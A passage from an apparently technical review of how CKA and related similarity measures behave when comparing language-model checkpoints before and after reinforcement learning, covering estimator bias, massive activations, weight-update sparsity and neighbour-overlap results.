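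Pooling also reduces the number of rows in the matrix. A thousand documents of 500 tokens each give 500,000 rows without pooling and 1,000 with it. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the pooled matrix has far fewer rows than columns, and ordinary CKA is unreliable in that case.

### Why few inputs push ordinary CKA up

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared two unrelated matrices of random numbers, each with 1,024 rows. The first had 1,024 columns, and the second had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose as the second matrix gained columns, even though the matrices were unrelated.

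The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each token's dot product with itself. Suppose X and Y are N × D matrices of independent noise with variance 1. A token's dot product with itself is a sum of D squares, so it is about D in both models. Its dot product with a different token is a sum of D terms of random sign, so it averages zero and its square averages D.

In CKA's numerator, the N diagonal entries contribute about D² each, and the other entries cancel on average. That leaves ND². In the denominator nothing cancels, because every entry is squared. The diagonal again gives ND², and the roughly N² other entries add N²D. So for two unrelated models

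CKA ≈ ND² / (ND² + N²D) = D / (D + N)

Murphy and colleagues cite a slightly more exact formula from the statistics literature, which reduces to D/(D + N + 1) for two matrices of equal width.

Real hidden states are not uniform noise. A few directions carry much of their variance, so their effective number of dimensions is lower than D. The usual measure of it is the participation ratio

R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

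where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components. R equals D if all directions have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Repeating the count above with unequal variances puts R in the place of D. The table gives the approximate CKA of two completely unrelated models.

| Number of inputs | All 4,096 directions equal | Participation ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
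| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.002 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |

The same count works for partly similar models. If c is the score that unlimited inputs would give, and the two models spread their variance in the same way, ordinary CKA is about (R + Nc)/(R + N). This is a weighted average of c and 1, with most of the weight on 1 when N is small. With N = 1,000 inputs and R = 4,096, a true score of 0.5 would come out as 0.90. The absolute error is small for nearly identical checkpoints, but the bias shrinks any real change by the same proportion, so a drop from 1 to 0.95 would look like a drop to 0.99.

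The remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Statisticians call CKA's numerator, up to a constant, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Let K and L be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. Write sum(K) for the total of all entries of K, and k for its list of row totals, with sum(L) and l defined likewise. The unbiased estimate is then

HSIC(K, L) = [tr(KL) + sum(K)·sum(L)/((N−1)(N−2)) − 2(k·l)/(N−2)] / (N(N−3))

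The first term compares the entries that remain. The other two do the centring, since the usual method would refill the diagonal. Debiased CKA is HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L). It can range from −1 to 1, and in the random-matrix test it stayed near zero at every width. Kornblith and colleagues had added this version in an update to their original paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that publications kept using the uncorrected one.

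Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance, so the correction can't remove all the bias. The estimate of HSIC is unbiased, but a ratio of unbiased estimates generally isn't. As an alternative, they study the squared distance between the two centred kernels, without CKA's normalisation. This distance has an unbiased estimator, and their bound on its variance tightens as the two representations converge, which would suit a comparison of near-identical checkpoints.

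Debiasing can also make scores too low. Neuroscientists record only some of the neurons in a brain region, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that the standard debiased estimator can then be arbitrarily small even for perfectly aligned populations. This isn't a problem for language models unless a researcher samples neurons to save memory, because every neuron is available. Dependent inputs are a more likely problem. The correction assumes that inputs are independent, which 10,000 tokens from 20 documents are not, since tokens from the same document are related.

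A simple check is to shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each token in one model is paired with an unrelated token in the other, and recompute the score. When Murphy and colleagues did this with brain scans and image networks, ordinary CKA hardly changed, so most of the original score had not come from a shared response to particular images. Debiased CKA fell to zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 on shuffled pairs, with 25,000 inputs and at most 2,048 dimensions. By the formula above, ordinary CKA could have been as high as 0.08.

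Leaving out a chance baseline can reverse a conclusion. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) examined how the alignment between BLOOMZ language models and vision models changes with the size of the language model. Using the best-scoring layer of each model, CKA showed a strong upward trend of 0.89. After subtracting the average score of shuffled pairs, the trend was −0.29. Taking the highest score from many layers raises the score expected by chance, and this baseline can also change with model size.

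### Massive activations

A low participation ratio reduces the sampling bias, but it also means that a few directions determine the score. In language models, the number of such directions can be very small. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found hidden states in which a few values were thousands of times larger than the rest. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,000 and the median about 0.2. On a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 values were this large. They always occurred in the same two neurons, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

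These values appear abruptly, at layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B, and stay almost constant until shortly before the output. They also hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages over many texts, mean accuracy on five question-answering tasks stayed at 68.9%. Setting them to zero lowered it to 36.8%, so the network evidently needs these values, but as fixed constants.

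CKA weights each direction by its variance, so these constants can dominate the score. Suppose the first token of a 1,000-token text has a hidden state of length 3,000, close to what the LLaMA2-7B values imply, and the other tokens have hidden states of length 25. The direction of the large hidden state then has a variance of about 3,000²/1,000 = 9,000, and all other directions together have 625. If unrelated activations of the same size replaced everything except the large direction, CKA would still be at least 9,000²/(9,000² + 625²), or 0.995, mostly because both models have a very large hidden state at the first token.

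Leaving out the first token removes much of this, though in some models delimiters and words such as "and" and "of" also have massive activations. Mean-pooling doesn't solve the problem. A value of 2,500 on the first token adds 25 to the average of a 100-token document and 5 to the average of a 500-token one, while ordinary values are near 0.2. The largest direction of the pooled matrix would then mostly reflect document length, which is the same for both checkpoints. Wang and colleagues clipped extreme values and scaled every row to the same length before computing CKA, which limits the effect of these activations.

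Models differ in how strongly this affects them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models of this kind one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the largest values were only 30–40, and it took hundreds of components to account for the same share of the variance. But Sun and colleagues show massive activations in LLaMA3-8B. The two studies may have recorded different tokens, and leaving out the first token would be enough to explain the conflict. If so, two papers could report quite different CKA scores for the same pair of checkpoints with neither making an error.

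A few "rogue" dimensions can also affect neighbour overlap. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that they can dominate the cosine similarity between token representations, and with it the choice of neighbours. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

### Block structure and dominant data points

Researchers saw this effect in image networks before they understood it. A CKA map is a grid of CKA scores between every pair of layers, usually within one network. In very deep or wide networks, the map often contains a large bright square, where consecutive layers all score close to 1 with one another. This "block structure" seemed to mean that dozens of layers were doing nearly the same thing.

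Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small group of images. In the block's layers, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance, so CKA between two layers reduces to the squared correlation between their first components. A few images had values on this component orders of magnitude larger than most others. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another network of the same design with different random starting values.

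Removing the 10% most dominant images made the block disappear in all three networks tested, which confirmed that those images caused it. In one network, removing 1% was enough. Solid blue images strongly activated the network whose dominant images were blue, but solid white images did not. The block therefore reflected a real property of each network, its strong response to a particular background, but gave very little information about how the layers processed the other 90% of the images.

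The first token in a language model has large activations and affects the scores in a similar way to the blue images. Two image networks with different starting weights had different dominant images, so their scores with each other were low. A reinforcement-learned model, however, starts as a copy of its predecessor and is likely to keep the same dominant tokens, which raises the score between them.

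### CKA maps without the largest channels

In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the largest channels (called neurons here) contribute in current models. They were training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-4B, partly by matching hidden states. To find which layers of the two models corresponded, they computed linear CKA for every pair of layers on 200 texts of up to 512 tokens.

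The scores in the middle of the map averaged 0.98 and hardly varied, so they were almost no use as a guide. In the small model, the 15 layers just above the bottom one all had the same best match, layer 6 of the large model. Some middle layers reached 0.99 before any training, when the two models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of channels with the largest average activation from each model, 20 of 2,048 in the small one and 25 of 2,560 in the large one. The best-matching layers were then closer in relative depth, and the match between the two last layers was only 0.38. Removing these channels also cut a cosine similarity between matched hidden states from 0.88 to 0.29. Layers 16 to 26 of the large model were still not the best match for any layer of the small one.

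The removed channels matter to the model's performance. When Yang and colleagues left them out of the training objective, the small model's final MATH-500 score fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. This fits the finding that zeroing massive activations ruins a model. Masking the channels in a measurement still shows whether agreement extends beyond the largest ones, and both the masked and unmasked scores are worth reporting.

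### Moving part of the data

Large directions can also drive CKA down. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a simple change to a set of centred hidden states X. Keep a subset S where it is, and move all the other points by the same distance in the same direction. Let ρ be the share of points in S. As the distance grows without limit, the CKA between the original and the altered set tends to

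ρ/(1−ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean squared norm of X) × √R

where R is the participation ratio and ‖mean of S‖ is the length of the average hidden state in S.

The formula follows because, once the shift is large enough, the second Gram matrix reflects only which points moved. CKA then measures how much of the variance in the original data lies along the difference between the moved and unmoved points. If that share is small, the score is low.

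If ρ is 0.1, the ratio of squared lengths is 0.1, and the participation ratio is 25, the limit is (0.1/0.9) × 0.1 × 5 = 0.056. Yet a linear classifier, which decides by taking a weighted sum of the neurons, gives exactly the same answers on both sets if the shift is perpendicular to its weights, because such a shift leaves every weighted sum unchanged.

Davari and colleagues tested CKA on an image classifier with nine layers. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and shifted a subset of them in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations soon fell close to 0, while a single linear classifier still sorted both sets with more than 90% accuracy. They also tested artificial data made up of two clouds of 10,000 points each. Moving one cloud a fairly short distance brought CKA below 0.2, although the points within each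 cloud kept their positions relative to one another.

The theorem also applies when the subset is a single point. With 10,000 points, ρ/(1−ρ) is 1/9,999. If the point's original squared length was average and the participation ratio is again 25, CKA tends to 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 hidden states are the same in both sets. In the image classifier, the point had to move a long way for this to happen.

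In a language model, massive activations put some tokens far from the rest. Fine-tuning can change which tokens these are. In the one case Sun and colleagues found, Mixtral-8x7B lost its massive activations on line breaks when its developers tuned it to follow instructions. Suppose the first token and one line break in a text have equally massive activations pointing the same way, and tuning removes the one on the line break. If these two tokens dominate the variance, CKA falls to about 0.5, regardless of what happened to the other tokens. A low score between two checkpoints could therefore come from a change at a single line break.

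The harmless shift in the theorem is harder to achieve in a transformer than in front of a linear classifier. Before each sublayer, the transformer divides the hidden state by its overall size. A very large shift would increase that size and so shrink all the other values, as Sun and colleagues observed on tokens with massive activations. This would usually change the outputs of later layers unless their weights compensated for it.

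### Training a network to have a chosen CKA

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce particular CKA scores. They started from a small image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and continued training it to reproduce its original outputs while matching a CKA map of their choice. The procedure put more weight on reproducing the outputs whenever accuracy fell too far.

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy after training |
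|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High between first and last layer | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

"Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning" shows that networks can be trained to make their CKA maps look like a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In larger networks, this kind of training removed the block structure from the maps of wide models, which then resembled those of narrow ones. In the classifier with high CKA between all layers, training had pushed the representations of some images of one class far away from everything else. This is the same kind of shift as in the paper's theorem, although the training objective did not specify it.

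In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to use low CKA similarity to build ensembles (groups of networks that work together) whose members would learn different things. On images, these ensembles clearly beat ensembles whose members differed only in their random starting values, but no version of the method did so in language modelling. In these tests, changing the CKA between language models did not make them differ in a way that helped on unfamiliar text.

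### How far these results reach

The manipulation experiments show that CKA can change while accuracy stays nearly the same, but not that this happens in ordinary training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no term that rewards high or low CKA, so there is no reason to expect it to find the contrived solutions that Davari and colleagues optimized for. The CKA maps they altered also compared layers within one network, and networks with equal accuracy can still give different answers on some images. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of the transformations they describe. They advise the most caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as it is for many openly released models.

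The theorem is mainly a reason not to read too much into a low score. Base and reinforcement-learned checkpoints usually score high, which a large one-sided shift can't explain. In a more relevant experiment, Davari and colleagues compared the early layers of three image networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one untrained. CKA between these layers was fairly high, although the networks' filters looked nothing alike and were not equally useful for classification.

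When checkpoints of one lineage get a misleadingly high score, the most likely cause is inherited massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that these activations mostly keep their positions and values through instruction tuning, except in Mixtral. Yang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B, a reasoning model of the same architecture and lineage. The two share 14 of their 15 largest channels (93%), and their corresponding layers had an average CKA of 0.983, compared with 0.684 for the Qwen3 pair of different sizes. The shared channels could account for much of that 0.983, but so could real agreement throughout the representation, and the unmasked score can't distinguish between the two.

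Recomputing the debiased score without the first token and the largest 1% of channels would show whether the rest of the representation also agrees. This takes little extra work, because the researcher already has the activations. A score that stays near 1 is much stronger evidence of similarity, although it still gives little weight to the directions with the least variance.

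## CKA scores between reinforcement-learned models and their starting checkpoints

The most direct CKA evidence comes from PRISM, which Runwal and colleagues released in March 2026. They kept three checkpoints of each model: the base model, the model after mid-training, and the mid-trained model after RLVR. There is no SFT stage between the last two, so comparing them shows the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

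### Three models and three kinds of text

The CKA comparison covers three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Granite-3.3 and LLaMA-3.1 are ordinary transformers. Nemotron-H is a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which pass information along a text in a different way.

Runwal and colleagues gave all three checkpoints of each model the same 200 texts from each of three sources: Wikipedia, C4 (a collection of web pages) and GSM8K (school-level math word problems). They averaged the hidden states over each text, which left 200 rows per layer, and computed linear CKA layer by layer. They repeated the calculation on 20 random samples of 100 texts to see how much the choice of texts affected the scores.

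The table shows the lowest CKA between the mid-trained and reinforcement-learned checkpoints in any layer across those samples. The last two columns give the pass rate on MATH-500 before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Wikipedia | C4 | GSM8K | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
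| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

The standard deviation across samples was at most 0.0001. LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H each gained more than 21 percentage points while their hidden states stayed almost identical as measured by CKA.

The pass rates come from 200 problems held out of the reinforcement learning data, with eight attempts at each and a limit of 7,680 tokens per answer. LLaMA gained much less on the main MATH-500 evaluation, which allowed about 32,000 tokens, rising only from about 73.5% to 77%. Some of its larger gain on the 200 problems may come from learning to finish within the token limit, since mid-trained models sometimes fell into repetitive loops and the reinforcement learning penalised repetition and missing stop tokens. The two tests also used different problems, so the token limit may not explain the whole difference.

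### Where mid-training lowers the score

Scores between the base and mid-trained checkpoints are much lower. On GSM8K, Nemotron-H's score fell to about 0.41 at layer 48 of 52, then recovered to 0.75 at the last layer. Granite scored lowest at its last layer, with about 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.89 on the other two sources. A figure caption in the appendix gives Granite's minimum on GSM8K as 0.55. LLaMA changed most on web text, with a minimum of 0.71 on C4 at layer 29 of 32, compared with about 0.78 on GSM8K.

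The lowest scores are all late in the network, but only Granite's is at the output. These low scores also show that the protocol can detect a change, so the scores near 1 after reinforcement learning don't come from a measurement that always returns 1. This is a weak test of sensitivity, because mid-training changed the weights hundreds of times as much as reinforcement learning did. An index that detects the larger change could easily miss an important part of the smaller one.

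A third curve in the published plots compares the base model with the reinforcement-learned one. Mid-training took place between these two checkpoints, so the dips in the curve are not effects of reinforcement learning. The curve almost coincides with the one for the base and mid-trained models, but this adds no independent evidence, because it follows from the score of 0.9993 between the mid-trained and reinforcement-learned models. The arccosine of CKA is an angle that obeys the triangle inequality, and 0.9993 corresponds to 2.1°. If the base and mid-trained models score 0.41, the base and reinforcement-learned models must therefore score between 0.38 and 0.44.

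Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the Granite and Nemotron-H base models, but they report no CKA scores for those runs. PRISM therefore does not show whether reinforcement learning preserves a base model's hidden states as well as it preserves a mid-trained model's.

### Reading scores this close to 1

The scores are easier to compare as distances from 1. For Nemotron-H, 1 − CKA is 0.0007 on GSM8K and 0.0001 on Wikipedia, so the distance is about seven times as large on mathematics. The ratio is four for LLaMA and three for Granite.

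These ratios are rough because the scores have only four decimal places. A reported 0.9999 could be anything from 0.99985 to 0.99995, which puts Nemotron-H's ratio between about 4 and 15. Even so, the gap is larger on mathematics in all three models.

The sevenfold gap also overstates the difference in the hidden states, because 1 − CKA grows with the square of the angle between the two tables of similarities when that angle is small. Nemotron-H's angles are 2.1° on GSM8K and 0.8° on Wikipedia, a ratio of about 2.6.

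GSM8K texts are all short word problems, so their averaged hidden states probably vary less than those of Wikipedia passages. A disturbance of the same absolute size would then be a larger share of the variance on GSM8K and lower CKA more. The lower CKA on GSM8K therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning changed the representation of mathematics most, even though mathematics was a large part of the training.

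A noise floor would help separate these explanations. This is the score for two checkpoints whose difference is known to be unimportant, such as a model and a copy whose weights have been changed by random noise of the same size as the real update. PRISM doesn't have one, so we can't tell how much of a gap of 0.0007 reflects anything the model learned. Resampling the texts doesn't solve this, because it only shows how much the score depends on the choice of texts.

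Small samples are a lesser worry. PRISM uses the ordinary CKA formula, without debiasing, and the minima come from samples of 100 texts. By the approximation in the previous section, a participation ratio of 25 would shrink the true gap by a fifth, so Nemotron-H's measured gap of 0.0007 would correspond to a true gap of about 0.0009. In the extreme case where all 4,096 directions had equal variance, the true gap would be about 0.03, and the corrected score would still be 0.97.

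PRISM is less clear about centring. Its formula is correct only for centred matrices, but the paper defines X and Y as mean-pooled hidden states and does not mention subtracting the column means in the main text or the appendix. Without centring, two otherwise unrelated representations would score at least 100/101, or 0.99, if in both models the squared length of the average hidden state were ten times the total variance.

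The dips after mid-training reduce this concern a little. An average that dominated both Gram matrices would keep the score near 1 whatever else changed. The base and mid-trained Nemotron-H models scored 0.41 at layer 48, so an average can't have dominated both matrices there, but it could still have raised the scores at other layers.

The GSM8K inputs are problem statements, so PRISM's CKA scores don't cover the hidden states a model produces while it reasons. The pass rates, however, depend on the solutions the models write, which are typically 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. Averaging over each text also dilutes any change confined to a few tokens.

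### How far the weights move

The hidden states change little largely because the weights change little. Runwal and colleagues divided the Frobenius norm of each weight update by the norm of the original weights. By this measure, mid-training changed Granite's weights by 17.5% and Nemotron-H's by 11.2%. Reinforcement learning changed both by about 0.03%, 580 times less for Granite and 370 times less for Nemotron-H. Most of the change during reinforcement learning happened in the first 200 to 400 of about 1,000 steps.

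The training settings could explain much of the contrast. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate 100 times lower than mid-training and ran for 1,000 steps instead of 25,000. Both stages used AdamW, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance travelled would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and mid-training would move the weights 100 × √25 = 500 times as far as reinforcement learning. This rough estimate is close enough to the measured ratios that they are poor evidence of anything special about learning from rewards.

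CKA does not fall in proportion to the weight change. Mid-training moved Nemotron-H's weights 370 times as far as reinforcement learning did, but on GSM8K it turned the model's table of similarities only about 30 times as far (up to 66°, compared with 2.1°). The angle can't exceed 90°, which limits the measured effect of mid-training. Still, reinforcement learning seems to have changed the hidden states more per unit of weight change.

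*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives better evidence that reinforcement learning itself favours small changes. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same model with SFT and with reinforcement learning, using overlapping ranges of learning rates. For the same accuracy on a new task, reinforcement learning moved the model's output probabilities less. They then compared four training methods on science questions. The two that trained on the model's own answers produced small shifts, and the two that trained on fixed answers produced large ones, whether or not the method also penalised wrong answers.

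Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers the model already gives with some probability, whereas SFT can raise the probability of text the model would almost never have written.

The size of a weight update is a poor indicator of its benefit. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, the weights changed about as much as they did when starting from mid-trained checkpoints (0.04% for Granite and 0.02% for Nemotron-H), and the changes were spread across the parts of the network in similar proportions. Yet the Granite base model's AIME score stayed near zero.

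Mid-training Granite on two data mixtures, one with science and one without, changed its weights by 17.5% and 17.7%, but in quite different directions (the cosine similarity between the updates was 0.52). After both models underwent reinforcement learning on the same data, the one mid-trained with science data scored 52.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and the other scored 35.5%.

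The direction of the updates may also help keep CKA high. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that RLVR leaves the largest singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged and barely rotates the corresponding directions, while SFT rotates them much more. RLVR also tends to avoid the individual weights that contribute most to those directions. When they trained only those weights, training progressed slowly. When they froze the large ones among them and trained the remaining weights, about 70% of the total, training came close to an ordinary run.

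The leading directions of the weight matrices probably contribute heavily to the high-variance directions of the hidden states, which dominate CKA. If so, RLVR makes many of its changes where CKA is least sensitive. Zhu and colleagues studied weights rather than hidden states, so this link is plausible but still needs a direct test.

### Conflicting figures for unchanged weights

Many papers describe reinforcement learning updates as sparse, meaning that most weights do not change. The reported share of unchanged weights ranges from 36% to 96%, partly because papers define "unchanged" differently.

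*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which drew attention to the effect, treated a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Since this tolerance is absolute, a weight of 0.000001 could double and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was exactly the same before and after training. Runwal and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 1% of its value.

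| Rule for an unchanged weight | After reinforcement learning | After other training |
|---|---|---|
| Moves by at most 0.00001 | 68.5–96.0% (includes preference tuning) | 6–15% (SFT) |
| Stored value is identical | 36.3–91.7% | 0.6–18.8% (SFT) |
| Moves by less than 1% | 93.5–95.9% | 2.7–9.3% (mid-training) |

The 1% rule is lenient because most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are between 0.39% and 0.78% apart. A weight can therefore move to the next value and still count as unchanged. When Runwal and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1%, so that in practice only weights with identical stored values counted as unchanged, the unchanged share for Granite fell from 95.0% to 82.3%. About seven in ten of the weights that changed by this stricter measure had moved by less than 1%.

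The PRISM figures are therefore not comparable with those in the primacy bias study by Nguyen and colleagues, which reports 53.8% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained with GRPO on mathematics. That study does not define its sparsity column, but its numbers match those of Zhu and colleagues, so it presumably counts identical stored values. By that rule, training changed 46.2% of DeepScaleR's weights and 17.7% of Granite's, a ratio of 2.6. Comparing the 53.8% with PRISM's 95% for Granite would instead give a ratio of about nine.

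One entry in the later table also looks misplaced. Nguyen and colleagues report 69.5% unchanged for an SFT model, Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, but Zhu and colleagues report 0.6% for the SFT step and 69.5% for the reinforcement learning that followed.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move half that distance before its stored value changes. At PRISM's reinforcement learning rate, this takes roughly 120 steps in the same direction, even if the optimiser keeps a more precise copy of the weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

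Zhu and colleagues likewise removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. They argue that rounding does not fully explain the sparsity, because separate runs from one starting checkpoint tend to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. Sparsity also depends on the length of training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell during training with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

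Changing a small share of the weights in every layer can still affect every hidden state, so a high share of unchanged weights doesn't guarantee a high CKA. It also doesn't mean that most of the network was irrelevant to what the model learned.

### A nearly linear update

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues offered a related explanation for the small change in hidden states. They argued that RLVR works in a "lazy" regime, in which training adjusts how a network uses its existing features without learning many new ones. In this regime, the outputs should change almost in proportion to the change in the weights.

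To test this, they took the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. They calculated how sensitive each logit was to each weight at the starting checkpoint, then used these sensitivities to predict the logits after training:

z_lin = z₀ + ∇z₀ · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after training, z₀ is the vector of starting logits, and ∇z₀ holds the sensitivities. KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measures how far the predicted next-token probabilities are from those of the real trained model.

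The linear prediction was close for the four RLVR models, with a KL divergence of 0.06 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and between 0.04 and 0.13 for the other three. It failed for the two SFT models, with a KL divergence of 12.73 for DS-Distill-1.5B, the model from which DeepScaleR started, and 17.9 for the other.

This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a low KL divergence could simply mean that the model had moved a short distance. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough distance. For small updates, the linear approximation's error in the logits grows with the square of the update's size, and KL divergence grows with the square of that error, so halving the update would cut the KL divergence by a factor of about 16.

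Nguyen and colleagues do not report the KL divergence between each trained model and its starting checkpoint. For DeepScaleR, a divergence of 1 would mean that the linear prediction captured most of the change, while 0.06 would mean that it did no better than assuming no change. They do report that predicted and actual log-probabilities match closely, token by token, but this would also happen if training had barely changed the model.

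Other results fit the lazy account better. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the sensitivities changed much less after reinforcement learning than after SFT, and the principal angles between hidden states before and after training were also smaller. Runwal and colleagues interpolated between the weights of the mid-trained and reinforcement-learned checkpoints and found no sharp drop in the pass rate along the way.

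However, this regime may not last. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear prediction began to fail. High CKA after 1,000 steps is therefore weak evidence about much longer runs. A nearly linear update can also still matter, because a small shift in the logits can change which token the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer.

### Other comparisons

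Few other studies have used CKA on reinforcement-learned models. Shenfeld and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model, with SFT and reinforcement-learned versions that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, CKA with the starting model was 0.94 for the reinforcement-learned version and 0.56 for the SFT version.

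The scores of 0.94 for reinforcement learning and 0.56 for SFT come from CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbours of each other in both models. CKNNA leaves out the large distances between unrelated texts, so 0.94 does not necessarily mean more change than PRISM's 0.9999. The 0.94 and 0.56 are easier to compare because they come from the same index and the same kind of text. They suggest that reinforcement learning preserves the hidden states better than SFT, even when the two reach similar accuracy.

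Yang and colleagues report an average CKA of 0.983 between R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is lower than any of PRISM's minima. The models and training runs differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the amount of reinforcement learning, but related reasoning models do not always score 0.999. Chan and colleagues' study of embedding models, which convert texts into vectors for search, covers more pairs and uses several finer measures as well as CKA.

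*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of GRPO, uses cosine similarity to compare each example's hidden states before and after training, and leaves a full CKA comparison to future work.

A non-exhaustive search of papers from 2025 onwards found no SVCCA scores comparing an RLVR model with its starting checkpoint. One likely reason is that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing separately trained networks, as *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) notes. That study used both indices to compare models trained to forget part of their data with a model retrained without that data. SVCCA gave higher similarity scores than CKA did, so it is not always the stricter of the two.

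## Finer measures of change: neighbours, coordinates and subspaces

Linear CKA depends mostly on the few directions along which hidden states vary most, and it ignores any rotation of the whole space. Its score can therefore be near 1 even when other measures detect changes. Chan and colleagues applied five measures to the same pairs of checkpoints, and the measures disagreed. After a long run of reinforcement learning, linear CKA stayed high, but on average more than a third of a token's five nearest neighbours had changed.

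### Five measures on one set of reasoning traces

Chan and colleagues' five measures compare the models at three levels. Two compare coordinates, by correlating each neuron with the neuron of the same index in the other model and by examining how much the best Procrustes rotation mixes neurons. Two compare geometry, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Linear CKA compares the overall arrangement of tokens, and neighbour overlap compares the local arrangement. The fifth compares function, by training a linear classifier on one model's hidden states and applying it unchanged to the other's.

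The main RLVR pair is DS-Distill-1.5B and NV-ProRL, which came from a prolonged run. The main SFT pair is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DS-Distill-1.5B, so the two pairs cover consecutive stages of one lineage. The stages differ in both training method and amount of training, so comparing them can't show which of the two is responsible for any difference in the results. Six more RLVR pairs range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

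A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the text by solving mathematics problems with its reasoning written out, and another model discarded the wrong solutions. The main comparisons use only the 32 correct solutions to the hardest problems, with no limit on length. Each token is one row, without pooling. Unlike PRISM's CKA scores, these comparisons cover hidden states in the middle of long derivations, and neither model in a pair wrote the text. But tokens from 32 documents are far from independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of rows.

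Linear CKA stayed high for the RLVR pair and dropped for the SFT pair. Chan and colleagues publish these scores as heat maps rather than numbers, so they can't be compared closely with PRISM's 0.9993. Neuron-by-neuron correlations showed the same contrast, although the prolonged run lowered them more than other RLVR runs did. A news-topic classifier also transferred better across the RLVR pair than across the SFT pair.

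### Neighbours change while CKA stays high

The table gives the overlap in each token's k nearest neighbours, averaged over layers. The last two rows compare the same pairs after Chan and colleagues trained each model further to produce text embeddings.

| Pair | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DS-Distill-1.5B | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| RLVR: DS-Distill-1.5B and NV-ProRL | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
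| SFT pair after embedding training | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| RLVR pair after embedding training | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.531 |

Because these are Jaccard scores, an overlap of 0.455 at k = 5 means that the two models share roughly three of five neighbours, and 0.577 at k = 50 means they share about 37 of 50. The SFT pair shares about 12 of 50. The Jaccard score also ignores the order of the shared neighbours, as Klabunde and colleagues note.

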